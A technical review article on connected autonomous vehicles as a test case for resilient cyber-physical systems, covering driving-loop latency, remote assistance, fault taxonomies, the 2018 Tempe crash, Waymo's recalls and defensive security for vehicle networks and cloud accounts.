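# Connected autonomous vehicles as a test case for resilient cyber-physical systems

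## Vehicles that drive themselves and depend on networks

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process in a continuous loop. Examples include power grids, insulin pumps, drones, factory machines and connected autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles, roadside equipment, cloud services or remote staff. The best-known vehicles of this kind are robotaxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in four US states by January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator.

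Researchers who study faults and attacks in cyber-physical systems often choose vehicles as their example. Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues (2018) chose the connected autonomous vehicle in *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine two domains, connected transport and medical devices, in their survey of the field, *Digital Guardians*.

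### The driving loop

The driving loop starts with sensors. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (Liu and Gaudiot, 2021) describes a system in which cameras take 30 images a second, while radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) each scan the surroundings 10 times a second. A satellite receiver and motion sensors together update the vehicle's position 100 times a second.

Perception software turns this data into a list of nearby objects with their positions, headings and speeds. Other programs track the objects and predict their movements, and a planner then chooses a path, all 10 times a second. Bagchi and colleagues divide planning into three horizons: the whole trip, the next few seconds, and the next fraction of a second. A controller converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands, and sends one every 10 milliseconds to the actuators (the motors and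 valves that move the vehicle's parts). The sensors record the resulting change, and the cycle repeats.

The controller has to issue its command on time even when an earlier stage is late. If perception misses its deadline, the controller bases its command on outdated information about the road, which Liu and Gaudiot compare to driving blind.

In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) tested a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The average delay from perception to decision was 522 milliseconds, and passing messages between programs took 369 of those. A car at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) travels about 9 metres in 522 milliseconds. By letting the programs share memory, He and Shi cut the delay to 290 milliseconds, which they calculate would shorten an emergency stop by about 4 metres.

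Large learned planners can be even slower. In a road experiment in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the highest-scoring of six candidate planners took a median of 1.5 seconds to deliver a plan, but the deadline was 1.2 seconds. The model's computation alone met the deadline, but the steps before and after it pushed the total time over.

A vehicle can tolerate slow planning if a fast controller keeps correcting its course between plans. In simulations reported in *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception took about 16 milliseconds per cycle and the fast control path took less than half a millisecond. Slowing perception barely changed driving scores as long as the fast path kept computing fresh commands. But when the vehicle held each command until the next perception result, the same network's driving collapsed at five updates a second.

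### What the connections supply

Some of the vehicle's links feed this loop directly, and others support it indirectly. The links differ widely in how soon their loss matters.

Satellite positioning locates the vehicle. Because signals can weaken, Waymo does not rely on GPS alone, and its software matches live sensor data against a detailed stored map. A vehicle with that equipment can drive through a gap in reception, while one that relies more on satellites has less to fall back on.

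Maps supply information that changes slowly, such as lane lines, speed limits and the positions of traffic lights. Waymo's staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, then process the recordings and test the map before sharing it with the fleet (Waymo, 2020). Each car stores the map on board and uses its sensors to handle whatever has changed since, so it can tolerate a missed update. Having no map at all would be a bigger problem, since Waymo maps every area before it starts service there.

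**V2X** is direct radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or other road users. It can provide information that the vehicle's own sensors cannot, such as the presence of a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. Roadside computers could also plan paths for passing cars. Liu and Gaudiot found that the radio links of 2021 could not support this, because direct links lacked the bandwidth and up to 30% of messages on commercial cellular networks missed their deadlines. In 2026, Bagchi and colleagues still hold that every vehicle needs dependable perception of its own, because wireless links can be slow or absent. A vehicle designed this way can keep driving without V2X, but with less advance information about the road ahead.

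**The maker's cloud** does most of its work before the trip. It trains models, builds maps and runs simulations, which took more than 80% of the computing in the cloud system that Liu and Gaudiot describe. Operators also manage their fleets centrally. In its filing, Waymo reserves the right to change the operating limits of some or all vehicles, for instance in certain weather. Waymo says its vehicles do not need a constant wireless connection to operate safely.

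**Software updates** fix defects and add features. A vehicle can drive without the latest version, but it keeps the old version's defects. Over-the-air updates also increase the number of things the vehicle has to trust, as Bulusu (2025) points out in *SoK*, because the code that controls its movement can now change in the field.

**Remote assistance** is advice or confirmation from staff elsewhere while the vehicle still drives itself. Seven American operators described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, limits its staff to giving information and advice in situations such as an unusual road closure. Waymo reports having about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. It says most requests need no answer because the onboard software resolves the question first.

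If the network link fails, Aurora's trucks would pull off the road, and Waymo's cars can drive on to find a suitable place to stop. Motional and Nuro also program their vehicles to reach a safe state. These vehicles can thus drive without help long enough to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place, where the trip may end.

It is hard to judge from outside how heavily the fleets rely on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in. It also cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Operators had assured Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*,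 Koopman also objects to the industry's wording, arguing that a helper who tells the vehicle the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. His objection is persuasive, because a vehicle may check a suggested path against its sensors but has little with which to check the colour of a light it needed help to read.

### Why steering and braking stay on board

Perception, planning and control all run on the vehicle today. Bagchi and colleagues expect some perception and planning to move to other vehicles or roadside computers, but they rule this out for control, which has to respond within milliseconds.

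Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American assistance centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Motional told Markey's office that data takes 300 milliseconds to reach its staff and 80 milliseconds to return. At 40 miles per hour, a car would move almost 7 metres during that 380-millisecond round trip, not counting the time a person or remote computer would need to react.

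Simulated driving deteriorates abruptly at delays of this order. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delay to the commands of several driving models. The models completed at least 91% of routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most about 8% at 200 milliseconds, where collision rates were at least 83%. Driving scores declined more gradually in *SWIFT* (2026), from about 76 out of 100 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50 at half a second and 11 at one second.

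The exact thresholds are specific to those models and simulators. In *SWIFT*, a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second, so the scores reflect both effects. Neither experiment contradicts the half-second that He and Shi measured on a real vehicle, where a local controller can keep following the last plan. Moving control itself to a distant computer would remove that local correction, and every command would arrive late.

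Remote driving is risky because the wireless link can delay commands, drop out or carry a forged command. Waymo isolates steering, braking and the onboard map from the vehicle's wireless systems, and Aurora built its trucks without any means of remote steering or braking. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, but only once the vehicle is nearly stationary, and they can then move it at no more than 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the vehicle travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

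### Where the vehicle may drive, and who takes over

Engineers design a driving system for a particular set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. Waymo's domain in California covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day within a mapped area. It includes rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. A vehicle that meets conditions outside its domain should be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

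The engineering body SAE International grades automation from level 0 to level 5. The important boundaries here lie between levels 2, 3 and 4:

| SAE level | Who drives | Who responds when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while a person supervises constantly | The person, at any moment |
| 3 | The system, within its domain | A person, when the system requests it |
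| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system, by reaching a minimal risk condition |

Driverless robotaxis have to operate at level 4, which can be hard to distinguish from level 3. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that a vehicle arguably belongs at level 3 if it would simply stop in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not. On that reading, driving well in ordinary conditions is not enough to qualify a vehicle for level 4.

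### Faults, failures and resilience

A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the resulting departure from required behaviour. If a worn connector distorts the signal from a speed sensor, the connector is the fault, the wrong speed estimate is the error, and a collision caused by late braking is the failure. A second sensor might correct the estimate in time and prevent the failure. Attacks fit the same scheme because an attacker induces a fault on purpose. Bulusu further classifies faults by their origin, their effect and the system layer where they appear.

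Four related terms describe what engineers want from the whole vehicle. Ratasich and colleagues take the first three from earlier work on dependable computing:

- Reliability is the continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences.
- Security protects the system's availability and integrity, and the confidentiality of its data.
- Resilience is the ability to keep critical functions safe during faults, attacks and disruptions, and to recover afterwards.

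A vehicle can meet one of these goals and fail another. A robotaxi that parks at the kerb whenever a sensor briefly fails may be safe, but it is unreliable. Another may run for years without a breakdown and still accept forged commands, which makes it reliable but insecure. If those commands can reach the brakes, the vehicle is also unsafe.

Ratasich and colleagues adopt a definition of resilience that requires dependability to persist as the system and its surroundings change. Bagchi and colleagues define resilience as the ability to maintain critical functions and safety through adverse events, and they put more weight on recovery. In the earlier *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (2019), Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues distinguish resilience by design, which engineers build in beforehand, from resilience by reaction, which operates once something has gone wrong.

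The 2026 survey organises the subject into five themes. Resilience is a property of the whole system, since sound components can interact badly with each other or with their users. Data for training learned components is scarce, especially on catastrophic failures. Verification, testing and redundancy have to cover timing as well as correct output. Recovery rarely restores full function, so designers should aim for a "just good enough" state that preserves critical functions; a car, for example, might crawl to the shoulder. The last theme is people, who act only partly rationally and often play a different role in deployment from the one described in the design documents.

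### Why vehicles are a demanding test

Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but a car at speed would roll on without steering or stop in front of other traffic. Waymo therefore fits its cars with a second computer that can bring them to a stop, along with backup steering, braking and power supplies. These systems have to work among pedestrians and drivers who never agreed to take part.

Perception and prediction depend on learned models, which Bulusu describes as less stable and harder to interpret than traditional controllers, and highly sensitive to conditions unlike their training data. The vehicle also changes during a service life that may last decades, so evidence gathered at its launch slowly goes out of date. Ratasich and colleagues list ageing parts, new functions, replacement components and previously unknown attacks among the changes that can trigger faults.

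When thousands of cars run the same software, one defect can produce a common-cause failure, in which separate units fail together because they share a weakness. Large numbers of robotaxis have already stopped at the same time in San Francisco and in Wuhan.

Aircraft and medical devices share several of these traits. Ratasich and colleagues describe a software bug in the Boeing 787 that could shut down the power generators after 248 days of continuous operation. Every aircraft running that code had the bug. They also cite the recall of more than half a million pacemakers over fears that hackers could drain the batteries or alter a patient's heartbeat. But an airliner has a trained crew on board and a dispatcher following the flight from the ground, whereas Waymo's assistants answer single requests and do not watch the car between them. A pacemaker acts on one patient and does not have to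 deal with traffic. A car has the advantage over an airliner that it can usually stop within seconds if it can find somewhere safe.

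## Accidental faults and how they spread

Dirt on a lidar, a late message and an icy road are very different disturbances, but each can make a car stop too late. Bulusu compares disturbances by classifying each one in three ways:

- The origin is unintentional, adversarial or control-semantic. In a control-semantic fault, the software's model of the vehicle no longer matches the real one, as when a controller tuned for an empty truck has to steer a loaded one.
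- The layer is the place where the disturbance first appears: the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network. The estimator is the software that infers the state of the vehicle and its surroundings from measurements.
- The effect is a wrong value, wrong timing or a model mismatch.

Bulusu describes the control loop with three equations, in which k counts time steps:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

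yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

The first equation gives the vehicle's next state (its position, speed and heading) from its current state x, the command u and outside disturbances w. The second gives the sensor readings y, which include noise v. In the third, the controller π turns the estimated state x̂ and a goal r, such as the planned path, into a command.

A wrong value corrupts y or u. A timing fault delivers a correct y or u at the wrong step. In a model mismatch, f or h has changed but the software still calculates with the old version, so every signal can be intact.

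The taxonomy has no separate layer for maps or learned perception. Both fit best under the estimator.

| Accidental fault | Origin | Layer | Effect | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Unintentional | Sensors | Wrong value | The car misjudges where an object is |
| Sensor blockage | Unintentional | Sensors | Wrong or missing value | The car fails to detect a pedestrian |
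| Perception error | Unintentional | Estimator | Wrong value | The car predicts the wrong path for a cyclist |
| Wrong map | Control-semantic | Estimator | Model mismatch | The car follows a lane that no longer exists |
| Late computation | Unintentional | Controller or network | Wrong timing | Braking starts too late |
| Software defect | Unintentional | Any software layer | Any of the three | The car moves off when it should wait |
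| Actuator loss | Unintentional | Physical process | Model mismatch | The brakes deliver less force than the controller expects |
| Changed road friction | Control-semantic | Physical process | Model mismatch | The car needs more distance to stop than it has |

The categories can overlap. Brake wear starts as an unintentional fault, but it also becomes a control-semantic one if the controller's calculations are still based on full braking force. Maps, like software, can need correction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which concerns 672 Waymo vehicles, covers both an outdated map and outdated software.

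A car whose model assumes the wrong friction can badly misjudge its stopping distance, even when nothing has broken. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), a car can stop in about 14 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but it needs about 57 metres on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. Bulusu attributes a large portion of real-world failures to mismatches between model and machine. These mismatches often get through testing before release because a system can pass under normal conditions and then meet an untested combination of conditions in the field.

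### From a bent bracket to a late stop

Suppose a knock bends a lidar's bracket and turns the sensor by one degree. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a pedestrian is standing just inside the right edge of its lane, 50 metres ahead. The lidar still measures the distance correctly. But the software assumes the old mounting angle, so it places the pedestrian 0.9 metres too far to the right, on the pavement.

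The error changes form as it moves through the system. The sideways offset shrinks as the car gets closer, so the tracking software calculates that the motionless pedestrian is drifting towards the road at about 0.26 metres per second. A planner could easily treat this slow drift as noise and keep the car's speed and path unchanged. The controller then follows that plan accurately, with the steering and brakes working correctly.

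At 25 metres, the offset is still more than 0.4 metres. If the software detects the danger only then and takes half a second to respond, the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres, so the car stops just over a metre short of the pedestrian. If it started braking slightly later, it would hit them. The bent bracket is the fault, the software's wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position is the error, and the collision would be the failure.

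A correct measurement can do the same harm if it arrives late. The resulting position error is roughly the object's relative speed multiplied by the delay. A pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres during the 522 milliseconds that He and Shi measured between perception and decision, nearly as large an error as the bent bracket caused. If the car is closing on another vehicle at 10 metres per second, the error is more than 5 metres.

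Simple plausibility checks may miss a late sensor value because it lies within the normal range and was correct when recorded. A timestamp can show the value's age, but only if the clocks agree. Bulusu lists clock drift among the faults that misalign sensors and controllers.

Delay can also make steering unstable. Take a car that is 1 metre off the centre of its lane, with a simple controller that corrects 1.2 times the measured offset at every step. With fresh measurements, the offset goes from 1 metre to −0.2 and then to 0.04, and the car settles. If each measurement arrives one step late, the rule becomes:

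xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 1.2xₖ₋₁

The car now swings 1.4 metres to the other side, then 1.9 metres back, then almost 2.6 metres across again, even though every measurement was accurate. A gentler controller would tolerate this delay, but a long enough delay would make it unstable too. Bulusu describes a controller that engineers have proved stable at one sampling rate. A task in the operating system then overruns and, without anyone noticing, pushes the delay past what the proof assumed.

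### Why duplicated parts can fail together

Engineers often guard against faults by installing two of the same component. Suppose each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. But if 5% of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times higher. Making each computer's independent failures rarer would barely reduce this risk.

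Two computers that run the same software on the same data will usually make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs will usually miss it. Bulusu therefore distinguishes simple duplication from diversity. To get diversity, a vehicle can combine sensors that use different physical principles, or run several estimation methods and look for disagreement. One modelling error is then less likely to affect everything.

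A backup controller can also process its data later than the primary. BFT++, one of the systems in Bulusu's survey, sends each sensor input to the primary controller immediately and to the backup after a short delay. If an input crashes the primary, the system can remove that input from the backup's queue before the backup processes it. The designers had malicious inputs in mind, but the delay could also stop an accidental one from crashing both controllers. BFT++ relies on the vehicle's momentum to carry it safely through the brief gap in control, and it does not protect against an input that produces a wrong command without crashing the controller.

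Diverse sensors have a weak point too, because their data usually comes together in one place. If the software that combines or interprets that data is faulty, adding another sensor may not help.

### Broken parts and inadequate designs

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is one of two international standards that cover different kinds of accidental hazards. It deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily a driver could control it. The higher the rating, the more rigorously they must develop the system.

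ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the system works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

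ISO 26262 covers a camera with a failed chip, while ISO 21448 covers a healthy camera facing low sun. A second camera of the same type could take over from the one with the failed chip, but low sun would dazzle both. Learned perception falls largely under ISO 21448, because a neural network that misses a pedestrian may be doing exactly the calculations that its training produced.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

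On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no defect in any major mechanical system that could have affected the vehicle's performance.

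The timings in the sequence below come from the NTSB, and the details about the swerve plan and the late alert come from *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her as a stationary obstacle, then drops the plan on identifying a moving bicycle |
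| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot prevent it |
| 0.2 | It alerts the operator that it is slowing down |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The vehicle hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

When Uber's system first detected the pedestrian, the vehicle was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph, so it had ample room to stop. Tracking software needs a series of positions to work out where an object is heading. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's system restarted the tracking whenever it changed the pedestrian's label, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking into the vehicle's path.

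KPBS (2019) reported that the vehicle combined data from radar, lidar and a camera. These varied sensors were enough to detect Herzberg in the dark, but all three fed the same classification and prediction steps, so their variety could not make up for the faults in those steps.

Uber had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. *Blind Spot* says Uber's developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because they were known to be erratic. But even late braking can save a life by reducing the impact speed. By a rough calculation, firm braking that took effect 0.3 seconds after the system recognised the collision would have cut that speed from 39 to about 22 mph.

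Other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also cut its test crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber's weak safety culture for inadequate oversight.

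The crash fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262, because the system was inadequate for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was the company's assessment of a scenario it already knew, so it shows that Uber could correct this weakness but provides little evidence about others. Uber also made the Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

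### Waymo's recalls since late 2025

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. For a robotaxi fleet, the resulting recall usually means new software or tighter operating limits, and the cars may not need to go to a garage. Other operators have filed such recalls, including Cruise after a crash in 2023.

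Because its cars run the same software, Waymo estimates in its recall filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Its recalls have grown with its fleet, from 444 vehicles in 2024 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024) to 4,488 in November 2026 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Defect | Reported events | Remedy |
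|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Car moves off while a school bus is still signalling traffic to stop | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slows but does not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | One event, with nobody aboard | Weather and map restrictions, with a final fix to follow |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Car enters freeway construction zones at speed | 13 entries in April and May | Software update in June 2026 |
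| November 2026 | 4,488 | Car enters closed freeway lanes and keeps driving | 11 entries, no collisions or injuries | Suspension of freeway driving, with a fix to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Car responds wrongly to police directing traffic | One collision | Software update completed on 6 November |

The school bus defect arose when an update to one software function made another unsafe. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes indicated that a waiting car was in the bus's way. The car then moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The older function had not caused this behaviour before the update.

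The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

Cars still kept passing stopped buses, in at least one case because of the remote assistant's error mentioned earlier. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly and sent a query about whether the bus had active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

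In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate in 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but citation counts omit violations that nobody recorded or penalised.

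In the flooding case, detection worked but the response was inadequate. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, but continued at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day to exclude more of the conditions in which its cars might meet such a road. This reduced the cars' exposure to floods but did not improve their response to them.

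Faults in construction zones proved harder to fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the fleet detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some of these errors occurred because the cars failed to recognise the zone, and others because they gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo changed how the cars recognised construction zones and how they weighed them against other hazards, made the cars slow down when they detected a possible zone, and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

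Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but that three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

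## Attacks on one vehicle's networks, cloud accounts and sensors

Unlike accidental faults, which occur at random, an attacker can choose when and where to attack and which component to target. Duplicating parts therefore offers little protection, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one of two identical computers can exploit it in the other with almost no extra effort.

Attackers can disturb a vehicle's motion in two ways. In an intrusion, they gain access to the vehicle's computers or to the cloud accounts that send it commands. In sensor deception, they mislead a sensor without breaking into the computers, for instance with a forged satellite signal or an altered road sign. Forged V2X messages resemble both, since they arrive over a network and describe the road.

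In the control-loop equations, a forged command replaces u, while sensor deception changes the measurement y. Bulusu points out that physical attacks such as sensor deception bypass traditional cybersecurity defences. For example, passwords and encryption cannot detect that a genuine camera is pointing at a misleading sign.

### The CAN bus

A typical connected car has hundreds of small computers called electronic control units, according to *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026). Each one runs a function such as the brakes or the door locks. A telematics unit connects them to the maker's cloud over the mobile network and to phones over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It communicates with the control units over the CAN bus.

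The Controller Area Network (CAN), which dates from the 1980s, is a shared pair of wires on which every attached unit receives every message. A classic CAN message contains an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier labels the content (wheel speed, for example) and sets the priority when two units start to transmit together, but nothing in the message proves which unit sent it.

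A brake controller that receives a command with the right identifier cannot determine whether the driving computer or a compromised entertainment unit sent it. The checksum catches electrical noise, but any unit can calculate a valid checksum for a false message. *Resilient Shield* (Strandberg, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2021), a review of 52 published attacks on vehicles, describes two further weaknesses. CAN does not encrypt its traffic, so any attached device can read it, and a flood of high-priority messages can block the rest. In Bulusu's taxonomy, the flood is a timing fault because genuine commands arrive late or never.

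CAN's designers assumed a closed network. Anyone who could reach the wires could also have cut a brake hose, so protection against forged messages seemed to add little. Mobile connections later made remote access possible, but CAN's small messages left little room for authentication data.

One common scheme, from the industry partnership AUTOSAR, adds a 24-bit authentication code and 8 bits of a counter, which together fill half of an eight-byte message. The sender calculates the code with a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. A forger without the key would guess the code correctly about once in 16.8 million attempts. The counter lets the receiver reject an old message that has been recorded and replayed. A newer version of CAN carries up to 64 bytes per message, so the code and counter can take up a smaller share of it. But the code proves only that the sender has the key,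 so an intruder who controls a legitimate unit can still send false commands with valid codes.

### Gateways, signed updates and intrusion detection

A gateway is a computer that joins separate internal networks and forwards only permitted messages between them. It might let wheel speed pass from the brake network to the dashboard while blocking every brake command in the other direction. Its protection depends on its routing rules, because each unnecessary permission gives an attacker another possible path. *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment* (Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues, 2024), a threat analysis of a level 2 vehicle, observes that technical and organisational constraints often make these rules more permissive than the vehicle needs.

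Signed updates protect a vehicle's software from tampering. The maker signs each new version with a private key, and the vehicle checks the signature before installing it. Changing even one bit makes the signature invalid, so an intruder cannot pass off altered software as the maker's own without stealing the signing key. Signing does not stop anyone from exploiting a bug in genuine software, or protect against the maker's own mistakes, such as the update behind Waymo's school bus defect.

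Intrusion detection looks for traffic that breaks the normal pattern. Many CAN messages repeat at fixed intervals, so if wheel-speed messages normally arrive 100 times a second and the rate suddenly doubles, a second sender is probably forging them. An intruder who imitates the normal timing could evade this check. Detection alone also doesn't stop the brakes from acting on a false message, so the vehicle needs a safe response, such as isolating or restarting the affected unit.

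### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist drove it on a highway. They entered over the mobile network through the infotainment system, the computer that runs the car's screen and audio. A chip linked this system to CAN, the network that connects the car's controllers. The chip accepted new software without a valid signature, so they could replace its software and then send messages to the controllers.

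On the highway, they cut the engine's power to the wheels. At low speed, they could also disable the brakes, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States for a software update, as Öz (2026) recounts in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*.

The attack needed both an entry point from outside and a path from the infotainment system to the driving controls. Strandberg and colleagues describe a similar path in a BMW, where researchers compromised the infotainment system and sent arbitrary diagnostic requests over CAN. Stronger separation between systems inside the car would have limited both attacks, even if the entry points had remained open.

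### Where researchers now find flaws

Many newly reported flaws are in software outside the car. In a study published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, Srijita Basu and four colleagues examined 413 automotive software vulnerabilities recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database from January 2022 to September 2024. They cross-checked the records against other sources and found that 36.2% of the flaws were in external applications. According to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026), the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade.

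The headline of the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* only loosely matches these numbers. External applications were the largest single category, but chips and embedded software (23.5%) and telematics (14.8%) together slightly exceeded their share. These onboard systems are still vulnerable, and they are closer to the brakes than external applications are.

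Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating. A high rating does not mean that a flaw could affect a car's motion. Basu told Öz that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the study cannot show what share of cars someone could hack. Which flaws are publicly reported also depends on where researchers choose to look.

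The team separately scanned 20 open-source automotive projects with five tools and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that developers reuse). Several projects shared some of these libraries, so one flaw could make products from different makers fail, which is called a common-cause failure. Whether a particular car is vulnerable depends on the library version it contains and how its software uses the library.

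Wang and colleagues avoided some of the uncertainty of public reports by testing real vehicles. They ran eight competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, covering 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Each team looked for flaws in a car it had legitimate access to, then had to repeat its attack on another car of the same model without that access. The researchers received 890 submissions, including some from outside the competitions, and confirmed 649 distinct, exploitable flaws.

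Cloud platforms contained 37.8% of those flaws and infotainment systems 32.0%. The most common type, at 36.4%, was an authorisation flaw, which lets someone do something they have no right to do. For example, a cloud server might correctly identify a customer but fail to check that the customer owns the car the command is for. Perfect message authentication on the CAN bus would not help, because the command would reach the car through the maker's genuine service.

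The two studies use different categories, so their similar figures for cloud and external software do not exactly confirm each other. Wang and colleagues' sample is the stronger evidence that attacks work on complete cars. However, prize money and the time limit may have led teams towards flaws they could find quickly, so the percentages do not show how flaws are distributed across all vehicles.

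### The account flaws of November 2026

On 7 November 2026, the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry described flaws in the customer login systems of two unnamed car brands. An administration console on the login servers still had its default password. With access to those servers, the researchers could open a session for any customer, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026).

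The researchers tested the full attack in the United States in February 2026, using only their own cars and those of consenting owners. While the owner stood beside a test car, they unlocked it, started and stopped its engine, and locked it again. They could also see the car's location and operating data, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*. Both makers fixed the problem about two hours after they reported it.

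The owner might not have noticed, because the owner's app stayed logged in even after the researchers changed the account's login details, and they could divert its alerts to another phone. Shah also found a separate weakness in Australian systems, where an attacker could start with only a car's number plate. He does not give a date for a fix.

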